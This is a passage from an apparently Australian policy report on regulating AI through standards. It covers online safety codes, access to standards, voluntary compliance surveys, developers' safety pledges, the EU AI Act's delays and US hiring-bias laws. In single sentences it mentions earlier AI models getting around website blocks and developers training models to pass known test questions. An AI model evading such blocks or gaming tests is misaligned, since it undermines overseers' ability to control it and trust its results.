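
The move from the voluntary code to enforceable rules took about five and a half years. At that pace, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 would become law in early 2030.

### Online safety

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations get the first chance to write the rules, by drafting codes for services such as social media and search engines. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, registers a code if it offers adequate protection. If it doesn't, the Commissioner can replace it with an "industry standard", which is a statutory standard despite its name. A company that breaches the standard is immediately liable to a penalty, but one that breaches a code is liable only if it then ignores a direction to comply.

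The Commissioner used this power after refusing two of the first eight draft codes in mid-2023. One covered messaging and email, and the other a broad group of websites, apps and file storage. The drafts did not do enough to make companies find and remove known child abuse material. The Commissioner's standards kept that aim and require more detection, but they do not make companies weaken their encryption. They took effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusal.

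The standard for websites and apps also covers some AI services. If there is a real risk of people using an image generator to make child abuse or pro-terrorist material, the company that provides it has to take steps to prevent this. Platforms that distribute AI models have duties too. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts enforceable codes under the Act among the country's existing protections against AI risks.

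Industry can sometimes update a code faster than the Commissioner can write a standard. In June 2023, the Commissioner held back a draft code for search engines because Google and Microsoft were adding generative AI to search. Industry revised the code, and it was registered by September.

The maximum penalty for breaching a standard was $49.5 million in late 2025. In the best-known early case involving AI, the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services people had used to make fake nude images of Australian schoolchildren. The company then blocked Australian users. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, changed its terms of use after the Commissioner raised concerns. Both companies acted without being fined, which suggests the threat of a fine can influence foreign companies. But blocking Australian users does not help children elsewhere, and it may not stop Australians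 who disguise their location.

The Act's codes and standards already require companies to act before anyone complains, so Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* is only partly right to describe the Act as complaints-based. But the codes and standards deal mainly with illegal and harmful content, so they would not cover a model that broke into a Medicare portal.

### Old editions and automatic updates

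A law can refer to a standard as it was on a particular date, or to whichever edition is current. Australian regulations normally have to use the version from a particular date unless an Act permits otherwise. For example, the Australian Government's *Consumer Goods (Products Containing Button/Coin Batteries) Safety Standard 2020* (2020) adopts the 2018 edition of AS/NZS 62368.1 as it stood when the rule began.

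Fixed references let Parliament know exactly what it is making compulsory, but they go out of date. The Productivity Commission's *National Competition Policy analysis 2025* (2025) found 893 current Australian Standards in legislation and another 659 that were superseded, obsolete or withdrawn, so more than two in five were out of date. The 893 are about 12% of all Australian Standards. The industry department puts the share at one third, presumably because it counts references differently. Governments also disagree about which standards to adopt, and only 26% of the 893 apply consistently across federal, state and territory law.

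A standard can also become binding through another standard that refers to it. The Australian Toy Association's *Recommendations for Toys Powered by Button and Coin Batteries* (2020) describes a voluntary standard for electric toys that becomes compulsory in some states because a second standard refers to it. An Act that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 would have a similar effect on ISO/IEC 22989, because ISO/IEC 42001 relies on its definitions.

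In late 2024, Parliament amended the Australian Consumer Law so that mandatory standards can follow new editions automatically. The ACCC (2024) strongly supported the change, and Treasury found support among the businesses and others it consulted. Mandatory standards can now also draw on any standards body, Australian or foreign. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the ACCC is responsible for considering whether a foreign standard is safe enough before it advises the minister.

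Adoption is almost automatic, but the ACCC reviews each new edition first and can recommend that the minister reject it. In an example from the ACCC, a new edition goes under review on 1 January 2028 and suppliers can use it from 1 July 2028. The old edition remains valid until 1 July 2030, which gives businesses two years to sell their existing stock and redesign their products.

The main democratic objection is that a committee can change what the law requires without a vote in Parliament. Either house can usually disallow a minister's regulation, but not a new edition of an ISO standard. The ACCC's review answers part of this objection, since a public authority can at least reject the change. This process works well for a clause on battery screws, which few voters would want to debate, but poorly for changing how much bias or catastrophic risk people must accept. A law could keep such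 limits in a regulation while letting technical methods update automatically.

### Paying to read the law

A business may have to buy a standard to find out what the law requires. The Productivity Commission objects that this puts small businesses and startups at a disadvantage and makes them more likely to break the law by mistake. A federal minister called it "bizarre" that tradespeople had to pay to read the rules that apply to them (The New Daily, 2026).

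Taxpayers should pay for access to standards that have legal force, because everyone has an interest in being able to read them, including customers who want to know their rights. Standards bodies can argue that writing standards costs money and that sales put the cost on the people who use them, which is reasonable for a voluntary document. The government accepted the case for public funding in the 2026–27 federal budget. Pillai and Brain, in *Australian Standards win*, quote a commitment of $42.7 million over four years for free, read-only access to standards that federal, state and territory legislation refers to. That is almost $11 million a year, compared with the Productivity Commission's estimate of about $7 million, as reported by ALIA, the library association.

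The service was not yet running when Standards Australia published *Register your interest* (2026) on 25 August. SolarQuotes (2026), a solar industry site, expects little from it. An existing free service allows three documents a year for 24 hours each and excludes professional use. SolarQuotes fears that the new one will also provide files that users cannot print, copy or give to an AI system. The AI restriction would be strange for AI standards, since many small firms would want AI's help in reading them.

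The scheme also leaves gaps. AS ISO/IEC 42001 would become free only if legislation referred to it, so a company that needed it for a contract would still have to pay. Some of the standards behind the button battery rule come from foreign publishers. The 2024 reforms encourage more references to foreign standards, so Australia may pay for free access to its own standards while its laws rely increasingly on foreign ones.

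### Trade rules

International trade rules limit how far Australia's product rules can depart from international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires countries to base product rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In a 2002 dispute about which fish could be sold as sardines in Europe, the WTO's appeal judges held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate. Countries must also notify each other of many proposed rules. For example, the Bangladesh Trade Portal passed on a notice that Australia was reviewing its limits on lead in toys, which gave exporters a chance to comment.

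These rules leave considerable freedom. Wilson (2025) reports in *Billions could be saved by harmonising standards across Australia, Productivity Commission says* that only 22% of the 893 current standards in Australian law are identical to international ones, although some of the others have no international equivalent. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a talking toy but probably not to a chatbot that a company sells online, which looser rules on services would normally cover.

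A 5-point limit for hiring tools would not obviously conflict with TS 12791, which leaves the number open. A requirement to use a uniquely Australian test would be harder to defend if an international one worked just as well. Caution also makes practical sense because most AI developers are foreign, and they may release new products later in a small market with its own paperwork requirements.

### The duty to comply with updated standards

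EconoTimes reports that the proposed duty on frontier companies is to comply with new standards, while So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, reports that it is to respond to them. If a bill required compliance with future ISO standards, it would give a private committee power over the law. If it only required companies to "respond", they might be able to read a new standard, explain why they disagreed and carry on as before.

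The new regulator would do better to make the standards itself, as regulations. These can take effect as soon as the government registers them and remain in force unless a house of Parliament disallows them, so parliamentary scrutiny need not delay them. The regulator could adopt a numbered version of the AI Safety Institute's tests and replace it when the institute issued the next one. Companies would then know which version applied, and Parliament would know that the regulator had chosen it.

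The ACCC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. In its example, the old edition of the standard ends two and a half years after the review starts, and a frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time. AI companies have no old stock to clear, so the regulator could allow weeks for a new test and a few months for a change that required retraining. If the deadline is very short, though, a developer may rush a safety fix and break something else.

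OpenAI has offered to help the government draft the legislation, according to So. Its knowledge would be useful, and the government could use it without leaving the company in charge by following the online safety model. Developers could propose a code by a fixed date, and the regulator could replace it if it was too weak. But Parliament should also set a deadline for the replacement, since a 19-month gap like the one in 2023–24 would reward companies for submitting a bad draft.

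Frontier companies should also have to prove they comply, as battery suppliers do, because they hold nearly all the evidence. The requirements should be free for anyone to read. The exact test questions are a rare case where secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The regulator could publish the method and the pass mark, and let a parliamentary committee see the questions in private.

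Finally, the bill will have to deal with companies that meet every current standard and still cause harm. A safe harbour would protect such a company even if its staff knew about a danger the standards had missed. Without any protection, a company could never be sure it had done enough. A presumption of conformity is a sensible compromise, provided the regulator can rebut it with the company's own records. If OpenAI had passed every required test before June 2026, but its logs contained cases of earlier models getting around website blocks in the same way, passing should not have protected it.

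## How far organisations follow voluntary standards

The third premise of the case for standards is that organisations will follow them. Australians largely depend on this until Parliament passes a law on frontier models or hiring tools. Nearly all Australian organisations that use AI claim to have a standard or guideline in place, but the average one reports only about a third of the practices covered in surveys. Leading AI developers have kept some of their voluntary promises and rewritten others. The record of older standards is more encouraging, mainly where customers or regulators were also watching.

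### From hearing about a standard to helping anyone

People use "compliance" loosely for several different things, which the table applies to the retailer with the hiring tool.

| What a survey might measure | What it would mean at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Awareness | The head of recruitment has heard of the Guidance for AI Adoption |
| Stated adoption | The retailer says it follows the guidance |
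| Practice | Someone tested the tool for bias and can produce the report |
| Outcome | The tool turns away fewer capable people than it otherwise would have |

An organisation can know about Australia's voluntary AI guidance without following it. A careful retailer might also test its AI tool without having heard of the guidance, so good practice does not prove that the guidance worked.

Many organisations that know about responsible AI practices may not follow them. The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* cites a study in which 78% of corporations were aware of such practices but only 29% had implemented them.

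### What Australian organisations report

The most detailed Australian evidence is Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). Fifth Quadrant, a research firm, surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI in organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. The National AI Centre sponsored the survey, which ran online in April and May 2025. Respondents were describing their own organisations, so they had some reason to rate them favourably.

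Of the organisations surveyed, 94% said they had an AI standard or guideline in place, but this includes organisations that had written their own. The AI Ethics Principles, which are only a list of eight aims, were named by 46%. About a third named the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, and about a third named the ISO standard for managing AI. Few of those naming the ISO standard can have held a certificate from a locally accredited certifier, because JASANZ did not accredit the first certifier for that standard until July 2025.

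Companies are more cautious in public than in surveys. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* summarises a study of 2,972 companies worldwide, in which only 13% said they aligned their strategy with a formal AI governance framework. The comparison is loose, since some of those companies may hardly use AI, but ticking a box in a survey is clearly easier than naming a framework that investors can look up.

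Fifth Quadrant also asked about 45 specific practices, of which organisations had implemented about 14 on average. Those in the lowest-scoring group had implemented only four or five, yet 81% of them said they had AI standards or guidelines, so an organisation's saying it has standards is very little evidence of what it does in practice.

Some answers are hard to reconcile. At least 76% of respondents agreed with each of eight statements based on the ethics principles, including that their organisation had a timely process for people to challenge its AI. But when Fifth Quadrant asked about practices, only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI decisions. Informal processes might explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

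Fifth Quadrant emphasises the gap between confidence and practice. In its survey, 58% of respondents were highly confident about human control of their AI, while 23% had implemented specific oversight measures, a gap of 35 points. This comparison is a little unfair, because those measures were for AI that learns or acts by itself, which many organisations may not have. A closer match is the 37% who had given people a way to intervene in critical decisions, which reduces the gap to 21 points. Fifth Quadrant also reports a gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring, but its figures (54% and 56% confident, 34% and 31% doing it) imply 20 to 25. Organisations seem overconfident, though by less than the reported gaps suggest.

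The overall score, by contrast, makes organisations look better than they are, because it gives credit for plans. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had implemented none would score 50 out of 100, and Fifth Quadrant would put it in the "Implementing" group. The average score was 43, one point lower than in 2024.

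More than two-thirds of organisations used AI from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, the lowest figure for any of the 45 practices. This is the most worrying result for the retailer's applicants because, if the retailer is typical, it bought its hiring tool without checking the vendor's claims.

There is some evidence that organisations take more care where more is at stake. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), organisations with high-risk uses such as recruitment had an average score of 58, compared with 34 for those with very low-risk uses. A sensible voluntary system would produce this pattern. However, the gap may instead reflect size and experience, because large organisations and experienced users of AI also score higher and may be the ones with the riskier uses.

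Fifth Quadrant later put its survey questions online as a self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 and argues that the closeness of this result to the earlier survey's average suggests a fair picture of the country. That is too optimistic, because the organisations in the two samples were quite different. In the self-assessment, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, against 28% in the earlier survey. Organisations that volunteer for an assessment are also unlikely to be typical, and neither set of answers was checked, so both could be wrong even where they agree.

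The self-assessment is still useful for comparing practices. Of these organisations, 45% had set up a committee for AI risk or governance, which is much easier than monitoring a system every week. Only 20% had robust processes for detecting problems once a system was live, and 21% offered some remedy to members of the public whom their AI had harmed.

### Small businesses and big banks

The National AI Centre also pays Fifth Quadrant to survey at least 400 small and medium businesses each month. The centre's *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of them had adopted AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of the businesses using AI said they checked its output before it affected customers. Far fewer told customers about their AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns.

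Even the figure for checking may be too high. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* shows that the survey's options begin with "We/We will", so a business can choose "We/We will check AI results" whether it already checks them or only plans to. Splitting each option into one for current practice and one for plans would easily fix this.

*Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting software company MYOB, which found that 85% of small and medium businesses had no formal policy on AI. Many of them don't use AI. A separate survey put AI use at 43%. If the two surveys describe similar businesses, the 15% with a policy make up at most about 35% of AI users. A two-person firm that uses AI to draft emails may not need a written policy, but one that uses it to screen job applicants probably does.

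Large financial institutions have far more money and staff for this work, but the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) found common weaknesses when it reviewed a selected group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees in late 2025. APRA (2026) then wrote to the whole industry, warning that risk management and assurance were not keeping pace with the use of AI. Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and did not examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour closely enough, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step-change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026).

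The supervisor's findings are better evidence of practice than any of the surveys, because a supervisor can ask to see documents. The institutions were not a random sample, but they are used to regulation and have departments for managing risk. If their boards rely on vendors' assurances, mid-sized retailers probably do too.

Better national figures may come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which has no product or guidance to promote. Its last business survey covered nearly 7,000 businesses, and the bureau's *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* announces more questions on AI for 2026–27. Questions about safeguards would be especially useful if they covered only what businesses had already done.

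### Promises by AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have made their own voluntary promises, which researchers have scored in different ways. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments that most of them had made to the US government in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after a summit in Seoul in 2024. The most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), graded nine companies on a wider range of safety practices.

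| Scoring | Method | Highest and lowest | Middle | A weak area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on companies' public documents | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Mean 53% | Protecting model weights (a model's trained files): 17% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 weighted criteria, based only on the frameworks | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Median 18% | Finding previously unknown risks: close to zero |
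| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Anthropic C+, Mistral F | Median D− | Preventing existential risks: nobody above D+ |

A low score from Wang and colleagues does not prove that a company broke its commitments. They counted only what companies had disclosed, and the companies had not promised to disclose anything except under one commitment on public reporting. A developer that protected its model weights well but did not disclose this would score zero for it. The commitments were also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their 480 judgements.

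All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, although those that made neither could get full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, and many of those used the same industry standard for recording where content came from. A precise technical standard may well have helped them keep this promise. But nobody can be sure that the promise to the White House changed anything without knowing what the companies would have done anyway.

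Stelling and colleagues found that the companies had promised little. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But inexperience does not fully explain the scores, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" where an outsider would most want a firm commitment. Six other companies had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so.

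The developer xAI shows how little a voluntary framework can bind a company. It released its model Grok 4 without a report of its test results, though xAI had committed in its framework to share them. A draft of that framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking. The final version, published a month after the model's release, had no such limits.

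More careful companies have also rewritten their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came too close to being dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is an advocacy group, and its index gives companies credit for answering its survey, so the exact grades deserve some scepticism and matter less than the changes to the pledges.

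A reasonable argument for those changes is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, a less careful one may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But this is also a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises, since every company can give the same reason for not stopping first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the index, that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

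### What certificates have changed elsewhere

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know its long-term effects, but companies have used similar standards for decades to manage quality, pollution and information security. Simply comparing certified companies with the rest would be misleading, because companies that are already careful are more likely to get certified.

Suppose that half of all companies are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, while the other half are careless and have a 15% chance. Certification changes nothing, but 60% of the careful companies get a certificate and only 20% of the careless ones do. The failure rates would be:

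certified: (0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%) / 0.8 = 7.5%

uncertified: (0.4 × 5% + 0.8 × 15%) / 1.2 ≈ 11.7%

Certified companies would fail about a third less often, even though certification had made none of them safer. Customers might still find the certificate useful as a sign that a company was careful, but a government requirement for every company to get one would not reduce failures.

Better studies match each certified company with a similar uncertified one and follow both over time. David Levine and Michael Toffel did this with nearly 1,000 Californian companies in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). Those that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching removes many of the obvious differences between companies, but others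 can remain. For example, an ambitious new manager might both seek certification and increase sales.

The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a closer comparison for AI, because pollution, like a biased hiring tool, mostly harms people who are not the company's customers. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government air pollution regulations, after adjusting for the fact that facilities chose whether to adopt the standard. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary management standard can protect outsiders. But the facilities already faced binding limits and government inspections, so the finding supports using standards alongside a law more than instead of one.

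Promises without independent checks have a worse record. The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found no sign that the programme's members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they were slower. At the time, the programme had few ways to punish members who did nothing. The safety frameworks of AI developers resemble early Responsible Care more than they resemble ISO 14001.

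Some companies also get a certificate and then ignore the standard until the next audit. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), a survey of certified companies in China by Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor, found that companies took quality standards more seriously when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failure. The retailer's job applicants can't monitor it or punish its failures, because they never see how it runs its hiring tool.

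Research on the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which is structured much like the AI standard, is less helpful. In *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (2016), Carol Hsu, Tawei Wang and Ang Lu found that certification had no significant effect on companies' financial performance, but the standard is meant to prevent breaches. Breaches are hard to study because companies often don't disclose them, and a certified company might report more of them because it is better at detecting them.

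AI has the same problem, since no public register counts the capable people whom hiring tools wrongly reject. Researchers could measure this by sending pairs of applications that differ only in something like the applicant's apparent ethnicity to certified and uncertified employers, ideally before and after certification. Nothing similar would work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to form a comparison group and nobody should wait for the most serious failures to happen in order to count them.

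### Practice for a future law

Supporters of voluntary standards can accept most of this evidence. Their best argument is that the standards prepare for regulation. Organisations learn what good practice looks like, certifiers and laboratories gain experience, and the government finds out which requirements work before it makes any of them compulsory.

The evidence that organisations learn from standards is fairly weak. In the 2025 Index, 44% of organisations with standards or guidelines said these had improved their compliance with regulation, but organisations are poor judges of what they would have done without them. The average score did not rise in the first survey after the Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out. That may be partly because many organisations were new to AI. The share of organisations in the top group still grew from 8% to 12%.

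The claim about assessors is better supported, because Australia had four accredited certifiers for AI management by September 2026 even though no law required companies to use them. A law on bias would also need laboratories that can test hiring tools.

The strongest evidence that voluntary documents matter is that governments have turned some of them into law. Australia did this with part of its code for smart devices. Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, and that the EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable models also requires frameworks. Those laws would have been harder to write if companies had not already been publishing such documents. Public scoring may have helped too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading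 companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its December 2025 edition.

Companies seem to prepare most seriously when they expect a law soon. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including xAI, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached and regulators were about to ask for them. In the same period, four of the five were retreating from their pledges to pause, which no regulator was going to enforce.

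The Australian government presented the voluntary guardrails as preparation for a law, then abandoned the law. A retailer that had paid for careful testing of its hiring tool gained no head start over a competitor that had waited. The 2026 proposals contain no duties for deployers either, so retailers will have good reason to wait for a bill before acting the next time the government asks them to prepare for a law.

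## How binding AI laws have worked and how they depend on standards

Australian ministers prefer standards to a general AI law mainly because they expect standards to keep pace with the technology. Experience abroad gives only limited support to this expectation, which is the fourth premise of the case for standards. In July 2026, the European Union (EU) postponed its main rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards supporting them were late. Other jurisdictions had suitable standards or did not need any, but ran into different problems, such as weak inspections, a lawsuit and a government's reluctance to fine anyone.

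### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, bans some practices and puts detailed duties on providers of high-risk systems. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. If the supplier of the retailer's hiring tool sold it in Europe, it would have to manage the tool's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A European retailer that used the tool would have lighter duties, such as telling applicants about it and choosing competent people to oversee it.

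The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that then follows the standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. Without a standard, a provider has to work out for itself how much testing is enough.

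In May 2023, 14 months before the Act's publication, the Commission requested standards on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity by April 2025. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) gives the next deadline as August 2025, but a JTC 21 presentation on the website of the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. By August 2026, JTC 21 had finished only one of the main standards.

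The table shows the latest stage reported for seven of them. Most of the information comes from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a status report from July, and the German date comes from DIN (2026), Germany's standards body. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October |
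| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation, which ran until 11 November in Germany |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Consultation over; committee working through comments |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | Consultation expected in September |

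JTC 21 has produced many other documents. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 18 published by July and another 35 under development. One of the 18 sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists need, so it is unlikely to help a supplier test a hiring tool.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and supports mainly one article of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by claiming that "This standard changes everything". A supplier that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its tool is fair. The standards on bias and data quality, which matter most to a rejected applicant, had not reached public consultation in July.

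In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to speed up their work by skipping the final vote on a draft if its public consultation went well and leaving any comments for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company could then get legal credit for following a clause that reviewers had already found faulty. EN 18286 seems to have gone to a final vote anyway, since Danish Standards reports that the member countries approved it in one.

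The process has also drawn complaints about secrecy. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. More openness is hard to reconcile with the demand for speed, because outsiders need time to read drafts and object to them.

### The postponement

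The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponing them took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

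The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) blames the delay on late standards and guidance, and on countries that were slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules. The lawmakers thought starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

Europe passed an AI Act, but its lawmakers then decided that companies were not ready to comply without more detailed documents, and waiting for standards delayed the law. This suggests that a country with an AI Act still needs standards, and that standards are not a quick substitute for legislation.

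The lawmakers did not strictly have to wait for harmonised standards, which are voluntary. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but those specifications were not ready either. A government that plans to rely on a standards committee therefore needs to have a substitute ready in case the committee misses its deadline.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time.

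The extra time may not be enough. EN 18286 took about a year to get from the start of its public consultation in autumn 2025 to the Official Journal. If consultation on the bias standard began in September 2026, as planned, and the standard takes as long, it will gain legal effect around September 2027. Suppliers would then have less than three months to adjust their tools before the duties began. If the standard were delayed by another three months, suppliers would again face duties before it had legal effect.

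The new law also clarifies a generous exemption for older systems. A provider that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A supplier could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. If it later redesigned the tool to make it fairer, it might have to comply with the whole Act, so the exemption could discourage improvements that applicants need.

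### The European rules that did not wait

Other parts of the Act went ahead. The first eight bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, took effect in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The amending law that postponed the high-risk duties also added a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

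A ban is usually easier to apply without a technical standard, but the ninth ban shows that lawmakers can do without one even when the test is fairly vague. It covers image generators that people can foreseeably misuse in this way, unless the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The lawmakers suggest measures such as filtering outputs and cleaning the training data, and they expect providers to keep up with the state of the art. Companies will argue about what is adequate, but Parliament and the Council thought the harm serious enough to start the ban without waiting for a standards committee to define the term. They could have made the same choice about some of the duties for hiring tools.

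The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Instead, the Commission relies on a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in about ten months, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers can use the code to show they meet their duties, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

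A provider that rejects the code still has to obey the Act. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, would have to show compliance another way. This makes the code much stronger than developers' voluntary promises to the White House. It's also a promising model for Australia's frontier duties, because experts can revise a code without waiting for an international vote. But its record is still short, since the Commission could not fine these providers before August 2026.

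### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, longer than any of the other laws discussed here. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. City officials wrote the formula for the audit themselves, so the city did not need a standards body. Writing the formula took longer than planned and delayed enforcement by about six months.

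As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, auditors compare groups by sex, race and ethnicity using an "impact ratio". This is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the group that it selects most often. The invented tool that shortlisted 50% of group A and 38% of group B would have an impact ratio of:

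38 / 50 = 0.76

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This tool's ratio was 0.76, even though it gave qualified people in both groups the same chance. Under the city's law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Unlike the ISO/IEC document on bias, the law does specify which measure to use, which makes audits easier to compare.

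Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. That is fewer than one employer in twenty, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law, which applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A retailer could avoid the law by saying that its recruiters give the ranking and the interview equal weight, and an applicant would have no way to check.

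Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that good, but employers with worse results also had more reason to stop using their tools or decide that the law did not cover them.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies published and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

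The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or almost $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. A fine that large would worry most mid-sized retailers if they expected enforcement, but the department mainly waited for complaints. Applicants who do not know that a tool ranked them have little reason to complain. The department has since agreed to train its staff and to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

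### Colorado and California

Colorado's experience shows that having standards ready does not guarantee that a law will start on time. In May 2024, the state passed a broad law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law named two documents that already existed, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A deployer's risk management had to be reasonable in light of such frameworks, and a company that followed one could have a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself.

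Legislators still delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, as Government Technology reported, and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies will instead have to keep records, tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions about them, and respect certain consumer rights. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

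An explanation would help a rejected applicant who had been wrongly marked as unqualified. It is much less useful for detecting bias, because it does not show how the tool treated everyone else. The old law would have required the company to look for bias across all applicants. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using recognised frameworks to show reasonable care, but they will have less legal reason to do so.

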